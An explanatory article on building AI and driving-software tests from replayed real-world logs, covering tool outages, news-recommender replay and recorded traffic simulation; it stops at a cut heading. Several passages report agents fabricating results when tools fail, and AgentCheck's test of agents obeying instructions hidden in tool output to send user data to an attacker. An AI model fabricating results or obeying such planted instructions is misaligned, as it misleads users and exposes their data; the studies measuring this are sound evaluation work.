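# Building realistic tests for AI systems from real sequences of events

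## What a test built from real events is, and what it preserves

Developers test an AI system by placing it in situations and scoring what it does. The *system under test* may be a language model, a car's driving software, or an agent, meaning a model that works through a task step by step and calls outside software ("tools") along the way. The situations usually come from one of three sources. Developers can write them or have a program generate them. They can draw each input separately from real data, so that no input carries information about the next, which is called *independent sampling*. Or they can take a stretch of real events and keep the events in their original order.

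Tests of how well agents cope with a changing world come in all three forms. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) compare their own test, *FutureSim*, with earlier ones. Vending-Bench puts an agent into a simulated economy with invented workings. ForecastBench asks separate questions about real future events. FutureSim replays three months of real news day by day, and the agent can revise its forecasts as new articles arrive. A developer could also deploy the agent in the real world and observe it, but Goel and colleagues point out that live deployments are slow, expensive and impossible to repeat exactly with a different model.

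A test like FutureSim is built from a *log*, a time-ordered record of real events such as clicks, conversations, vehicle positions, news articles or code changes. To *replay* a log is to present its events to the system under test in their original order. Replaying takes more work than drawing single inputs, but it preserves the information carried by the order of events and by which events occur together.

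### Events that depend on earlier events

Suppose an office assistant checks a calendar at every step. When the calendar tool fails, the assistant uses the last answer it saved, which expires after two steps. One or two failures in a row do no harm, but at the third the saved answer has expired and the assistant makes up an appointment.

Suppose an assistant fails when a tool is down for three steps in a row, and a log of 20 steps has outages at steps 9, 10 and 11. When the tester replays the log in order, the assistant fails at step 11. If the tester shuffles the steps, the tool is still down 15% of the time, but the failure occurs in only 1.6% of shuffles, because only 18 of the 1,140 ways to place three outages among 20 steps put them side by side. If the tester also gives each step to a fresh copy of the assistant, the failure cannot occur at all.

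The shuffle destroys *temporal dependence*, which means that what happens at one moment changes the probabilities of what happens later. Temporal dependence is common in machinery. *Comparing cost and performance of replication and erasure coding* (2013) gives the example of computer disks, where a week with more failures than usual makes another such week likely.

The services that AI agents rely on behave in the same way. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected the public status records of eight services built on language models. Between 14 February 2023 and 31 August 2024, ChatGPT had 70 full or partial outages totalling 5,185 minutes, or about 0.64% of the period. If each minute had failed independently at that rate, we would expect about 0.2 runs of three bad minutes over the whole period. The real outages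 lasted 74 minutes on average, so if each was unbroken, there were about 5,000 such runs, counting overlapping ones. (A partial outage affects only some users, so a single agent would have met fewer.) The outage of 10 April 2024 took three hours to resolve, so an agent that retried once a minute could have failed about 180 times in a row.

Invented faults tend not to look like this. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built RetryRealistic, a test bed in which agents work with real files and databases while the testers make chosen tool calls fail. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear up with probability one half at each retry, and the other six kinds of fault never clear up. Ten failed retries in a row therefore have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 for faults that can clear up, and 180 in a row are practically impossible, so the test bed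 has no equivalent of a service that stays down for three hours and then recovers. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) uses faults that occur exactly once, which rules out even a three-step outage.

The length of an outage probably affects how real agents behave, though not in the same direction as for the imaginary assistant. On faults that never clear, Kaynar and colleagues found that agents which retried a visibly failing call at most once then fabricated an answer in 20.7% of runs. Agents that retried three times or more fabricated one in 7.0% and admitted failure or gave no result in 82.2%. The agents chose how often to retry, so the comparison cannot prove that repeated failure makes an agent more honest. But short and long histories of failure do end differently, and a test that contains only short ones won't show how agents behave after long ones.

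### Rare conditions that occur together

A *joint rare event* is two or more rare conditions occurring at once, often far more frequently than if they were independent. For example, a traffic light may be out of order while a lane is flooded. Suppose each condition has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per scenario but, because storms cause both, the lane is also flooded in 20% of the scenarios with a broken light.

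The probability of the pair is the probability of the first condition times the probability of the second given the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002

That makes 20 cases in 100,000 scenarios. A tester who draws the two conditions separately gets both in one scenario in a million (0.001 × 0.001), or 0.1 cases in 100,000.

| Expected number in 100,000 scenarios | Conditions drawn separately | Real scenarios kept whole |
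|---|---|---|
| Traffic light out of order | 100 | 100 |
| Lane flooded | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 0.1 | 20 |

Each condition occurs equally often in both test sets, so comparing individual frequencies would not reveal a problem. But the pair is 200 times rarer in the set whose conditions are drawn separately, and 100,000 scenarios drawn that way have about a 90% chance of never containing it.

A tester who independently samples whole photographs of real junctions will still get the flooded lane together with the broken light, because both are in the same picture. But the tester will lose the pair if they build a scenario from separately drawn parts, or if the two conditions occur minutes apart and end up in different inputs.

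The 20% is made up, but gaps of this size do occur. In *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, Ford, Labelle and colleagues studied a year of machine failures in Google's data centres. Google stores data in several copies on different machines, and it becomes unreachable only when enough of them fail at about the same time. They found that 37% of failures came in bursts, defined as failures within two minutes of one another. They then fitted a model to the observed failures and compared it with one that had the same overall failure rate but no correlation. For data with three copies, the expected time until the data became unreachable was 6.8 million days with the correlations and 1.35 billion days without, a factor of about 200. With two copies the factor was 3, and with four it was about 20,000. The error from assuming independence therefore grows with the number of rare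 events that have to coincide, and people most want to rely on the assumption when that number is large.

There is less evidence for AI systems. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an incident entry with a machine-written summary, describes a day when ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at once. An agent whose fallback was a rival company's model would have had no fallback that day. A tester who treated the outages as independent and multiplied four small outage rates together would never have generated this case.

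### What invented tests do better

Logs contain only what has already happened, so they are not the better source for every purpose. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tests whether an agent obeys an instruction, hidden in a tool's output, to send the user's data to an attacker. A developer wants to know this before the first attack, when there is no log of one. A new tool also has no history of outages from which to build a test.

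Invented tests can also isolate a cause. A real log records an outage along with everything else that happened that day, so if the agent then does badly, it may be hard to tell why. AgentCheck runs an agent once with its real tools and records every response, then runs it again with one response changed. In one scenario, the user asks for the current population of India, and the changed response gives the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion instead of the current 1.43 billion. Three of the five agents tested presented the old number as current. Since the task and the other stored responses were the same in both runs, the changed response is the likely explanation.

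The same set-up lets a developer check a repair. The weakest agent in the study, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, passed 3 of 10 timeout scenarios without automatic retries and all 10 with them. Retries did not help in the scenarios with out-of-date data, where the agent passed 4 of 10 without them and 3 of 10 with them. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) compares recovery methods in the same way, testing each one on identical tasks, fault schedules and success criteria.

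Whoever invents a test also has the benefit of knowing the right answer. One agent in RetryRealistic reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750, because a faulty read had returned only half the rows. Kaynar and colleagues could confidently call this a fabrication because they had cut the data themselves, whereas with a real company's log there may be nobody who knows the true revenue. They could also compare kinds of fault on the same set of tasks, and found that agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with plausible but incomplete data, against 15.3% when the system denied them permission.

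The control is incomplete. In 118 of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the fault never fired because the agent never made the call that was supposed to trigger it. AgentCheck also injects only one fault at a time, so Mazumder and Lia did not evaluate compound or cascading failures. They could add pairs of faults, but they would have to decide which pairs to use, how often and in what order, and a designer has little basis for those decisions except a log.

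### How to build a test from a log

The steps are much the same in every field, and driving is a clear example. For *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) first recorded 100 hours of video from cameras mounted high above 15 intersections in Beijing, along with the state of the traffic lights and the weather. They then used detection and tracking software to turn the video into the paths of individual cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

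A test built from a recording leaves out whatever the recording missed. Yu and colleagues measured the effect by deleting road users who never came into view of the test car's own cameras, as if they had recorded the traffic from that car. Three of the four driving systems they re-tested scored higher without the hidden traffic (VAD, for example, rose from 62.3 to 65.9 out of 100), and one scored lower. The gaps made the test slightly easier for most of the systems, which is a worse error in a safety test than making it harder.

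The next step is to cut the log into *scenarios*. A scenario is a bounded stretch of events together with its starting state. Yu and colleagues scored the recorded paths for completeness and compliance with traffic rules, discarded scenarios with low scores, and kept 800 clips chosen to cover a range of manoeuvres, weather and times of day. This filtering presumably removed some of the drivers who ran a red light, although it would be useful to test a self-driving car on such cases. A test can lose *coverage*, the share of important situations it contains, as easily at this step as during recording.

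Then the builders must recreate the starting state. Yu and colleagues made digital copies of the 15 intersections, down to lane markings and nearby buildings, and loaded them into CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. *Environment fidelity* is how closely the rebuilt surroundings match the originals. For a coding agent, the surroundings would be the old versions of the files and the libraries they depend on. For a forecasting agent, they are a news archive that stops at the simulated date. Here the builders must also guard against *leakage*, which is information from after the simulated moment reaching the system under test, because the agent could then look up the outcome instead of forecasting it.

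Once the scene is in place, the builders insert the system under test. In each clip, Yu and colleagues picked one vehicle that had stayed fully visible throughout, removed its recorded path, and gave the driving software control of it, along with a destination and a few points from the original driver's route. They chose to have the rest of the traffic repeat its recorded movements.

The last step is scoring. They measured the share of routes that a system finished successfully, and a driving score that combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other infractions. If the builders keep every part of the test unchanged, another team can run it on another system and get comparable results, which is what *reproducibility* means here.

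### Open-loop, closed-loop and reactive tests

The decision about what responds to the system matters most. In an *open-loop test*, the tester scores the system's outputs, but those outputs do not change its next input. The driving software receives a recorded moment and proposes a path, and the tester measures how far that path is from the one the human driver took. The software then receives the next recorded moment, whatever path it proposed.

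In a *closed-loop test*, the system's actions change the state from which the next step starts. If the software steers left, the car moves left and its cameras capture a different view of the road. A *reactive simulation* is a closed-loop test in which the other participants respond to the system instead of repeating their logged behaviour. DriveE2E is closed-loop but not reactive, because the software steers the test car but the surrounding traffic does not respond to it.

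Waymo uses its driving logs in two kinds of test, according to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022). Engineers run the logs open-loop, at a single instant, to compare the software's reaction with a reference. They also run them closed-loop, starting from an instant in the log and continuing with simulated data, to judge quality and safety.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank systems differently. In the open-loop part of DriveE2E, VAD stayed closer to the human path than UniAD, with an average error of 0.89 metres against 1.08. When the two systems had to drive, UniAD succeeded on 47% of routes and VAD on 35%. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons for such reversals. One is that an open-loop test examines the software only in positions that a competent human driver reached, while in a closed-loop test the software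 must handle the positions its own driving leads to. Another is that a measure of distance from the human path can penalise a different path that is just as good. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, suggest another possible explanation, that small deviations build on one another until the car fails, but they did not test it directly.

Open-loop tests are still used because they are quick to run. Wang and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude faster than closed-loop tests and almost perfectly reproducible, whereas a closed-loop evaluation in CARLA takes hours per model and its scores vary between runs.

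### Divergence from the log

A log records one course of events, in which the original actor took one action in each state and a new state followed. The test is meant to show what would have happened if the system under test had been acting instead. The log shows this as long as the system does what the original actor did. *Divergence from the log* is the point at which the system acts differently, and after it the log no longer shows what would have happened. A longer log may include similar moments in which somebody acted differently, but it still cannot show what a different action would have led to at that particular moment.

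*Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation* (2022) points out that replayed vehicles cannot react to anything new. If the test car brakes where the original driver did not, the car behind keeps to its recorded path and may hit it, so the tester records a collision that an attentive human would have avoided. Replay can also make the system look better than it is. A driver who gave way to the original car will give way in every replay, even if the test car behaves badly enough that a real driver would honk. Replayed conversations have the same problem, since a user's second message was a reply to the old chatbot and may make no sense as a reply to the new one.

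A reactive simulation uses a model to predict how the other participants would have behaved, so its results are only as good as that model. Yu and colleagues decided against it partly because current models of road users can become unstable at crowded intersections. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but plain replay for testing, because a poor score could otherwise result from the behaviour of the simulated traffic. Replay is a reasonable way to get a clean comparison between systems, but it is a weaker basis for claims about safety because the replayed traffic doesn't react to the system being tested.

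AgentCheck returns stored responses as long as the agent makes the same calls as in the original run. Once the agent diverges, AgentCheck sends the new calls to the real tools, an option that exists for software tools but not for traffic. This works if the tools are still available and still give the answers they would have given at the time.

Some tests avoid divergence through the choice of task. A forecast does not change the news, so in FutureSim the log remains valid whatever the agent predicts. Similarly, Ford and colleagues at Google replayed observed sequences of machine failures to calculate how much data would have been unreachable under a different storage scheme. This is valid as long as the machines would have failed at the same times under that scheme. They also ran the replay with the schemes Google was using at the time and compared the prediction with what the company had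 measured. Anyone who builds a replay and still has the original system can make this check. It will expose mistakes in the rebuilt environment, but it is little help in testing what happens after a divergence, because the original system never diverges from its own log if it behaves as it did before.

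## Replaying logged clicks to test news recommenders

Unlike a forecast, a news site's choice of article changes what its log contains. The log shows only whether a reader clicked the article on the page, so if a new recommender picks a different article, the log doesn't show how the reader would have responded. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) presents a way to replay such a log and proves that the result is correct on average under two conditions. A site can meet one of them by design, but the other requires readers and articles to behave the same way throughout the log, which is rarely true of news.

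### The contextual bandit problem

The method comes from Yahoo, where the most prominent panel on the front page was the Today Module. Editors kept a pool of about 20 articles, which they refreshed every hour, and the site displayed one of them in the main position. Choosing that article for each reader is an example of a *contextual bandit* problem. (A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine, and choosing among articles of unknown appeal is like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.) In each round:

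1. A reader arrives, and the system receives some information about them, such as age, gender and past reading. This is the context, x.
2. The system picks one of K available articles.
3. The system receives a reward r, which is 1 if the reader clicks and 0 otherwise. It does not find out how the reader would have responded to the other K − 1 articles.

A *policy* is a rule for picking articles. A fixed policy always treats the same context in the same way, while a learning policy also uses its history of earlier rounds. A learning policy has to show some articles it has little data on (exploration), even though this may lose clicks it would have got by showing its current top-ranked article (exploitation). The measure of success is the click rate, the share of displays that lead to a click.

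The site could test a new policy by letting it serve some visitors. Like other live tests, this is expensive and hard to repeat. Li, Chu and colleagues (2011) point out in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* that a bad policy also annoys real readers.

### How the replay works

The site first sets aside a group of visitors and shows them articles picked uniformly at random, which produces the log. The tester then runs the new policy as follows:

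1. Start with an empty history and a total reward of zero.
2. Take the next event in the log, and give the policy the reader's context and the list of available articles.
3. Let the policy pick an article, using its history so far.
4. If it picks the article that the site displayed, reveal whether the reader clicked, add the event to the policy's history, and add the reward to the total.
5. If it picks any other article, discard the event. The policy learns nothing from it.
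6. At the end of the log, divide the total reward by the number of kept events.

This works because the divergence lasts for only one event. The next visitor is somebody else, whose response does not depend on what the previous visitor saw. By contrast, a car that turns left where the original driver went straight is still off the recorded route a second later.

The theorem assumes that the events are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each reader and their possible responses come from the same distribution D, whatever happened before. It also assumes that the site picked each logged article uniformly at random. Under these assumptions, any history of T kept events has the same probability in the replay as when the policy serves T live readers, so the average click rate over many replays equals the policy's true click rate.

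The proof goes one event at a time. Both processes start from an empty history. Suppose they have matched so far, and take the next event in the log. The probability that it involves context x, that the policy picks article a, that the log contains the same article, and that the reader responds with r is

D(x) × π(a given x and the history) × 1/K × D(r given x and a)

where π is the policy's probability of picking the article. The probability for a live reader is the same product without the 1/K. Since 1/K does not depend on the reader, the article or the response, discarding the mismatches thins out the log evenly, and the next kept event has the same distribution as a live one.

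If the old system didn't choose articles at random, replay keeps a larger share of events from some readers than from others. Suppose a site has two articles, and half of its readers are sports fans. Fans click the sports article 20% of the time and other readers click it 2% of the time, so a policy that always shows it would have a click rate of 11%. But if the old system showed it to 90% of fans and 10% of other readers, 90% of the kept events come from fans, and replay gives a click rate of 18.2%.

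If the site recorded the probability of each display, the tester can correct for this by discarding more events at random, a method called *rejection sampling*. Of the 1,000 readers in the example, 450 fans and 50 others saw the sports article. Keeping one in nine of those fans leaves 50 of each and gives the right average. But only 100 events remain, compared with 500 if the site had picked between its two articles at random.

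Random logging also loses clicks. In the 2010 replay, the best policy got about 1.8 times as many clicks as random articles did, so the site loses roughly 44% of the clicks it could have had from the readers it uses for logging.

### What the discarding costs

With 20 articles, the replay keeps one event in 20, so about 50,000 events remain from a log of one million. Testing a policy on a history of one million events would require the site to log about 20 million.

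For a fixed policy, discarding events mainly reduces precision, by an amount a large website can tolerate. Li and colleagues proved that the error shrinks in proportion to the square root of K/L, where L is the length of the log. If readers click 5% of the time, 50,000 kept events give a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.02 points if all one million events were usable.

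There is no such guarantee for policies that learn. For example, a policy might choose between two articles, one that everybody clicks and one that nobody does, and settle on one forever depending on whether its first reader is male or female. If half of the readers are male, its expected click rate is 50%, but any single replay will give either 0% or 100%, however long the log is. A single live test would do the same, so this is a fault of the policy more than of the replay. Sensible algorithms vary much less. Li and colleagues ran three of them 100 times each on random halves of a log with over 4 million visits. They tested ε-greedy, which usually picks the article with the best click rate so far and otherwise picks at random; UCB, which adds a bonus to the estimated click rates of articles it has tried less; and LinUCB, which does the same but also uses information about the reader. The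 standard deviation of the click rate was 2.4% of the mean for ε-greedy and under 1.5% for the other two.

Other methods waste less data in some cases. *Importance weighting* scores each mismatch as zero and multiplies the reward of each match by the number of articles, K, so with 20 articles one click counts as 20. The policy still gets no information from a mismatch. Many learning algorithms expect rewards between 0 and 1, and an exercise in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) requires students to adapt two of them to the wider range.

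Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2012), in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, combined rejection sampling with a model that predicts rewards, and allowed the sampling to keep more events than the unbiased rule permits. In a log of search pages with unequal display probabilities, plain rejection sampling kept about 900 of 20,000 events and their method kept about 13,000. Keeping extra events introduces bias, and each event that should not be in the history also affects what the policy learns afterwards. In a test with a learning policy, the method's typical error was half that of plain rejection sampling at a cautious setting (0.0089 against 0.0179), but five times as large at the loosest setting. If the policy picks a single article with certainty, the method still cannot use most of a log like Yahoo's, because under uniform logging 19 out of 20 events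 show a different article.

### The comparison with live traffic

Li and colleagues compared the replay with live results on the front page. For ten days in November 2009, one group of visitors saw random articles, which produced a log of about 40 million events. Another group saw whichever article had the highest estimated click rate, updated every five minutes. Li and colleagues treated the list of articles this system had chosen as a fixed policy and replayed it on the random log. The replayed click rates were very close to the live ones, both for each day and for individual articles with more than 20,000 live views.

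The live system often showed a reader the same article several times in a row, and someone who has ignored an article twice probably won't click it the third time. Readers in the random group usually saw something different on each visit. The theorem assumes there is no temporal dependence of this kind, so Li and colleagues counted consecutive views of one article by one reader as a single view before comparing click rates. The close agreement is for this adjusted click rate.

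Li and colleagues also compared three learning models. One showed the most popular article overall, another the most popular article within each of 18 groups by age and gender, and a third predicted each reader's chance of clicking each article. The site's business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page without this being recorded in the log, which interfered with the comparison, so they divided each model's replayed click rate by its live click rate for the same day. If replay treats all models alike, this ratio should be the same for every model on any given day, and plotting one model's ratios against another's should give a line with a slope of 1.

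The slope was 1.019 for the overall and group models over 16 days in May 2009, and 1.113 for the overall and personalised models over 18 days in May and June 2010. Each model had at least about 2 million views a day.

Li and colleagues concluded that replay preserves the relative performance of different models. This seems right when the differences are large. But a slope of 1.113 suggests that replay misestimated the relative performance of the personalised and simple models by about 11%. The main result of the 2010 paper was a 12.5% gain in clicks from personalisation, measured by replay, and an 11% error could hide most of that gain or double it.

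### Time acceleration

Discarding events causes a more serious problem than lost precision when testing policies that learn in a changing world. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014) point out in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* that a news article stays active for a few hours to two days, and that its click rate falls as it ages.

Suppose an article is in a pool of 20 for ten hours, and the log contains 200,000 visits from that time. A policy that served those visitors live would have 200,000 responses to learn from before the article disappeared. In the replay it has about 10,000, while the article still ages by ten hours. Relative to the number of responses the policy receives, the news changes 20 times faster than it would live. Nicol and colleagues call this *time acceleration*.

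A longer log doesn't help, because the next day's events are about different articles. More random traffic per hour would help, but the site would have to show random articles to 20 times as many readers as the policy is meant to serve.

Time acceleration favours policies that learn quickly, so it can change how policies rank as well as lower their scores. Nicol and colleagues simulated 20,000 rounds with ten articles. UCB learned quickly but could not adapt to individual readers, while LinUCB learned slowly but did better in the end. Replay would reproduce only the first 2,000 rounds, so a tester could choose the wrong algorithm. Nicol and colleagues suspect this has happened in practice, because an algorithm much like UCB, with no information about readers, won a competition that used replay on a public Yahoo log.

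Li and colleagues' 2010 paper contains some indirect evidence. They repeated their replay but let the policies learn from only a random fraction of the kept events. The table gives click rates relative to the rate for randomly chosen articles.

| Policy | Learns from all kept events | From 5% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, no information about readers | 1.594 | 1.541 | 1.354 |
| UCB, separate for five reader groups | 1.781 | 1.532 | 1.398 |
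| LinUCB, separate model for each article | 1.795 | 1.574 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, partly shared model | 1.730 | 1.588 | 1.482 |

Grouping readers raised UCB's click rate by 12% with all the kept events, but gave no advantage with 5% of them. One version of LinUCB came first with all the kept events but was 7% behind the other version with 1% of them. These are single runs, so the smallest gaps may be noise. Even the "all" column comes from a replay that had already discarded about 95% of the log, so the algorithms could rank differently again with a full live history.

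The comparison with live traffic was a weak test for this problem. The live learning models estimated clicks from the random group of visitors, so their own choices did not determine the data they learned from.

### The bootstrap remedy

Nicol and colleagues propose to give the policy back its missing experience by reusing events. Their method builds on the *bootstrap*, a statistical technique that imitates the collection of new datasets by drawing repeatedly from the one at hand. For a log of T events with K articles:

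1. Draw K × T events from the log at random, with replacement, so that each event appears K times on average.
2. Add a little random noise to each reader's context, so that the policy doesn't simply memorise the repeated readers.
3. Run the ordinary replay on this expanded log. It keeps about T events, as many as the policy would have had live.
4. Repeat the whole procedure many times and average the click rates. Their spread indicates how uncertain the estimate is.

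In simulations with ten articles, the estimates for LinUCB approached the true click rate with much less data than ordinary replay needed. The noise was important for small logs but made no difference for UCB, which ignores the context.

The bootstrap draws events at random, which destroys their order, so it is valid only while nothing changes. Nicol and colleagues so cut the public Yahoo log into about 630 portions, each with a fixed pool of articles, and applied the bootstrap within each one. Shorter portions preserve more of the real changes but give noisier estimates. Popularity can change even when the pool is fixed. *Sequential Monte Carlo Bandits* (2018) uses about 500,000 logged interactions with 20 articles from a single day, and estimates from a policy designed to track change showed some articles gaining or losing popularity over time.

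The bootstrap was also more accurate than ordinary replay on the Yahoo portions, but the benchmark was imperfect. Nicol and colleagues had no access to live traffic, so they replayed each full portion 100 times in shuffled order and treated the average result as the correct value. They then gave both methods only 1/K of the data and measured which came closer to that average. This shows that the bootstrap can make up for missing events under stable conditions, at least for UCB, the only algorithm they tried on real data. It is still unknown whether the bootstrap predicts live performance.

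The theory has a similar gap, because their proof covers only fixed policies, which do not learn and so do not suffer from time acceleration. For learning policies, they argue that a reasonable algorithm eventually settles down. That is plausible in a stable environment but offers little assurance when the articles change every few hours. They also acknowledge that the method gives up the unbiasedness that made replay attractive.

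### Recent work

Pires, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploitation Over Exploration* that replay is still widely used, often in a naive form. They compared several linear bandit algorithms with a greedy version that never explores on purpose. The greedy version matched or beat the others on 89% of datasets. They attribute this to bias in the test, because a log has no outcomes for many of the choices an exploring policy would make. Time acceleration would also favor greedy policies, since exploration reduces clicks early on and a shortened replay may end before the policy benefits from what it learned. But the study was entirely offline, so it can't rule out that greedy policies really are better on some of these datasets.

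In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) use replay for a narrower purpose at Thumbtack, an online marketplace. They want to know which short-term signal a push notification system should learn from, because the outcome they care about takes weeks to arrive. A replay can show how fast the system learns from each signal, which a single estimate of a fixed policy's value cannot. With five possible messages, the replay keeps only about a fifth of the events, so they look at the shape and order of the learning curves and ignore the actual values. That is sensible, although even the order can mislead if two curves would have crossed after the replay ran out of events.

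Testers can make use of changes that repeat. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, estimate how a policy would perform on a future date by giving weight to past events that share a feature with that date, such as the day of the week or the season. A separate model of rewards covers whatever the shared feature doesn't explain. They used one month of logs from the video app Kuaishou to train policies for the next month. Their best policy reached an estimated average watch time of 1.67 times the length of the video, against 1.48 for the best existing method. These results too are offline estimates, and they varied a lot between the ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.31.

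In their simulations, the method had no advantage when recurring patterns explained little of the variation in rewards. This limits its use for news, because even if readers behave similarly from one Monday to the next, the stories will be different, and last Monday's log will contain no clicks on the new ones.

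## Testing driving software in recorded traffic

Testers of driving software can't discard every mismatch, as in the replay of news clicks, because a car that has left its recorded path stays off it. They have to decide how the surrounding traffic moves from then on. The other vehicles can repeat their recorded movements, obey a simple driving rule, or follow a model trained on real traffic. This choice can change which driving system scores higher.

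### How a recorded drive becomes a test

nuPlan is a large set of recorded drives with a program that turns them into tests. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe how they built it from 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The system under test is a *planner*, the part of the driving software that decides where the car should go once other parts have worked out what is around it. The process has five steps:

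1. Software finds the road users in the recording car's laser scans and links the detections into a track for each one. Because it runs after the drive, it can use later scans to correct earlier ones, which makes the tracks more accurate than anything a car could compute on the road.
2. Human annotators draw a map with lanes, crossings and stop lines. Software infers the traffic lights from the traffic. If vehicles are crossing the junction in some direction, the light for that direction is green, and if they are slowing or waiting, it is red.
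3. Rules based on speeds and similar data pick out 73 types of scenario, so that uneventful lane-following doesn't dominate the results.
4. The simulator puts every road user where it was at the starting moment, and the planner takes over the recording car.
5. The planner proposes a path, and a controller converts it into motion that a real car could perform. Without the controller, a planner could escape a collision by jumping sideways.

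The score for a closed-loop scenario is a weighted average multiplied by the results of several checks. The average covers time to collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), speed limits (4) and comfort (2). Time to collision is the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if both continued at their current speed and direction. The checks cover collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress. A drive that scores 0.6 for progress and is perfect otherwise gets (5 + 3 + 4 + 2)/16 = 0.875, but a serious collision reduces the score to zero.

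The accurate tracks make the test less realistic, because a planner on the road has to work with worse ones. *REINS* (2026) presents a planner and measures the effect of less accurate inputs on a simulated motorway. Adding random noise equal to 10% of each variable's usual spread raised the planner's collision rate from 5.67% to 8.14%, and that of a rival planner, Plan-R1, from 12.83% to 19.87%. Karnchanachari and colleagues also left out night-time and heavy rain, because the tracks would have been poor, so nuPlan doesn't test planners in either condition.

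### A collision that would not have happened

Suppose the recording car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. In the log, the human driver of the recording car starts to brake for a junction after 5 seconds, slowing by 3 m/s every second. The driver behind starts braking equally hard one second later and stops 5 metres behind the recording car.

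Now a planner takes over the front car and brakes just as hard, but starts after 2 seconds, perhaps because it detected a pedestrian near the kerb. The replayed car behind continues at 54 km/h, since its recorded driver had no reason to brake until second 6. After t seconds of braking, the gap has shrunk by ½ × 3t² = 1.5t² metres. The 20-metre gap closes when t = √(20/1.5) ≈ 3.65, so the replayed car hits the planner's car at second 5.65, travelling about 39 km/h faster.

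This collision is an artefact, because the driver behind was responding to a car that braked at second 5, and that car is no longer in the scene. With the same one-second delay, the driver would have started braking at second 3 and again stopped with 5 metres to spare. The tester has learned that the planner brakes earlier than the human did, but not whether braking earlier is dangerous.

In *SimNet*, Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) counted one planner's rear collisions in replayed traffic and in traffic that reacts. The planner had 60 with replayed traffic and 2 with reactive traffic. The 60 were a mixture of false alarms and real mistakes.

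Replay also hid a fault in the planner, which was too passive in 32 cases with replayed traffic but in 124 with reactive traffic. Bergamini and colleagues attribute this to the planner having wrongly learned from its training data to base its movements on those of other cars. At a green light, for example, replayed cars set off on schedule whatever the planner does, and the planner may set off with them. If the other cars are reactive and wait for the planner, it may never move.

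nuPlan reduces the problem of false collisions by counting only those that are the planner's fault, and a car hit from behind usually isn't at fault. But this rule would also excuse a planner that brakes hard on an empty road for no reason, which really could cause a crash.

### Four ways to treat the other road users

The braking example turns out differently depending on how the tester sets up the traffic.

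| Arrangement | Car behind | Result of braking three seconds early |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Follows the log, as does the test car | No collision, but the planned position at second 5 is 13.5 metres short of the human's |
| Closed-loop, logged traffic | Keeps going at 54 km/h until second 6 | Collision at second 5.65 |
| Closed-loop, rule-based traffic | Brakes as soon as the gap closes | No collision |
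| Closed-loop, learned traffic | Does what a trained model predicts | Probably no collision, if the model is good |

The usual rule for reactive traffic is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000 to study traffic jams. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed v, the gap s to the vehicle in front, and the speed Δv at which it is closing that gap:

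acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, a is the maximum acceleration and b is a comfortable rate of braking. The desired gap s* is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance covered in a following time T, and an extra distance when the car is catching up with the one in front.

In the example, v₀ = 20 m/s, a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², T = 1 second and s₀ = 2 metres. While both cars travel at 15 m/s, the desired gap is 17 metres, the real gap is 20 metres, and the car behind keeps an almost constant speed. If the front car is 3 m/s slower, the desired gap rises to about 33 metres and the car behind brakes at about 2 m/s².

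In nuPlan, each IDM vehicle starts from its recorded position and speed and then follows the centre of its lane. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements, because Karnchanachari and colleagues consider their behaviour too uncooperative to model. So even in the reactive version of nuPlan, pedestrians and cyclists will run into a car that is stopped in their path.

The IDM fixes the rear-end collision, but it controls only a vehicle's speed, so the vehicle can't swerve, change lanes, or edge round a car blocking part of its path. This is the main reason for using learned traffic. Bergamini and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 hours of recorded driving to predict each vehicle's steering and speed one step at a time. When they placed a stationary car in front of a moving one, the simulated driver avoided a collision in 97% of scenes, while replayed drivers never did.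 But even when the test car followed its recorded path exactly, the simulated vehicles were on average 3 metres from their recorded positions after five seconds.

Making recorded traffic reactive can raise the collision rate. In a test on recorded motorway traffic, *REINS* switches vehicles within 50 metres of the test car from the log to the IDM once they begin to interact with it. The collision rate rose from 6.12% to 6.94% for its own planner and from 12.78% to 15.36% for Plan-R1, so the ranking of the two planners did not change. The increase may be because the recorded drivers had left room for the original car and the IDM vehicles left less.

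### nuPlan-R

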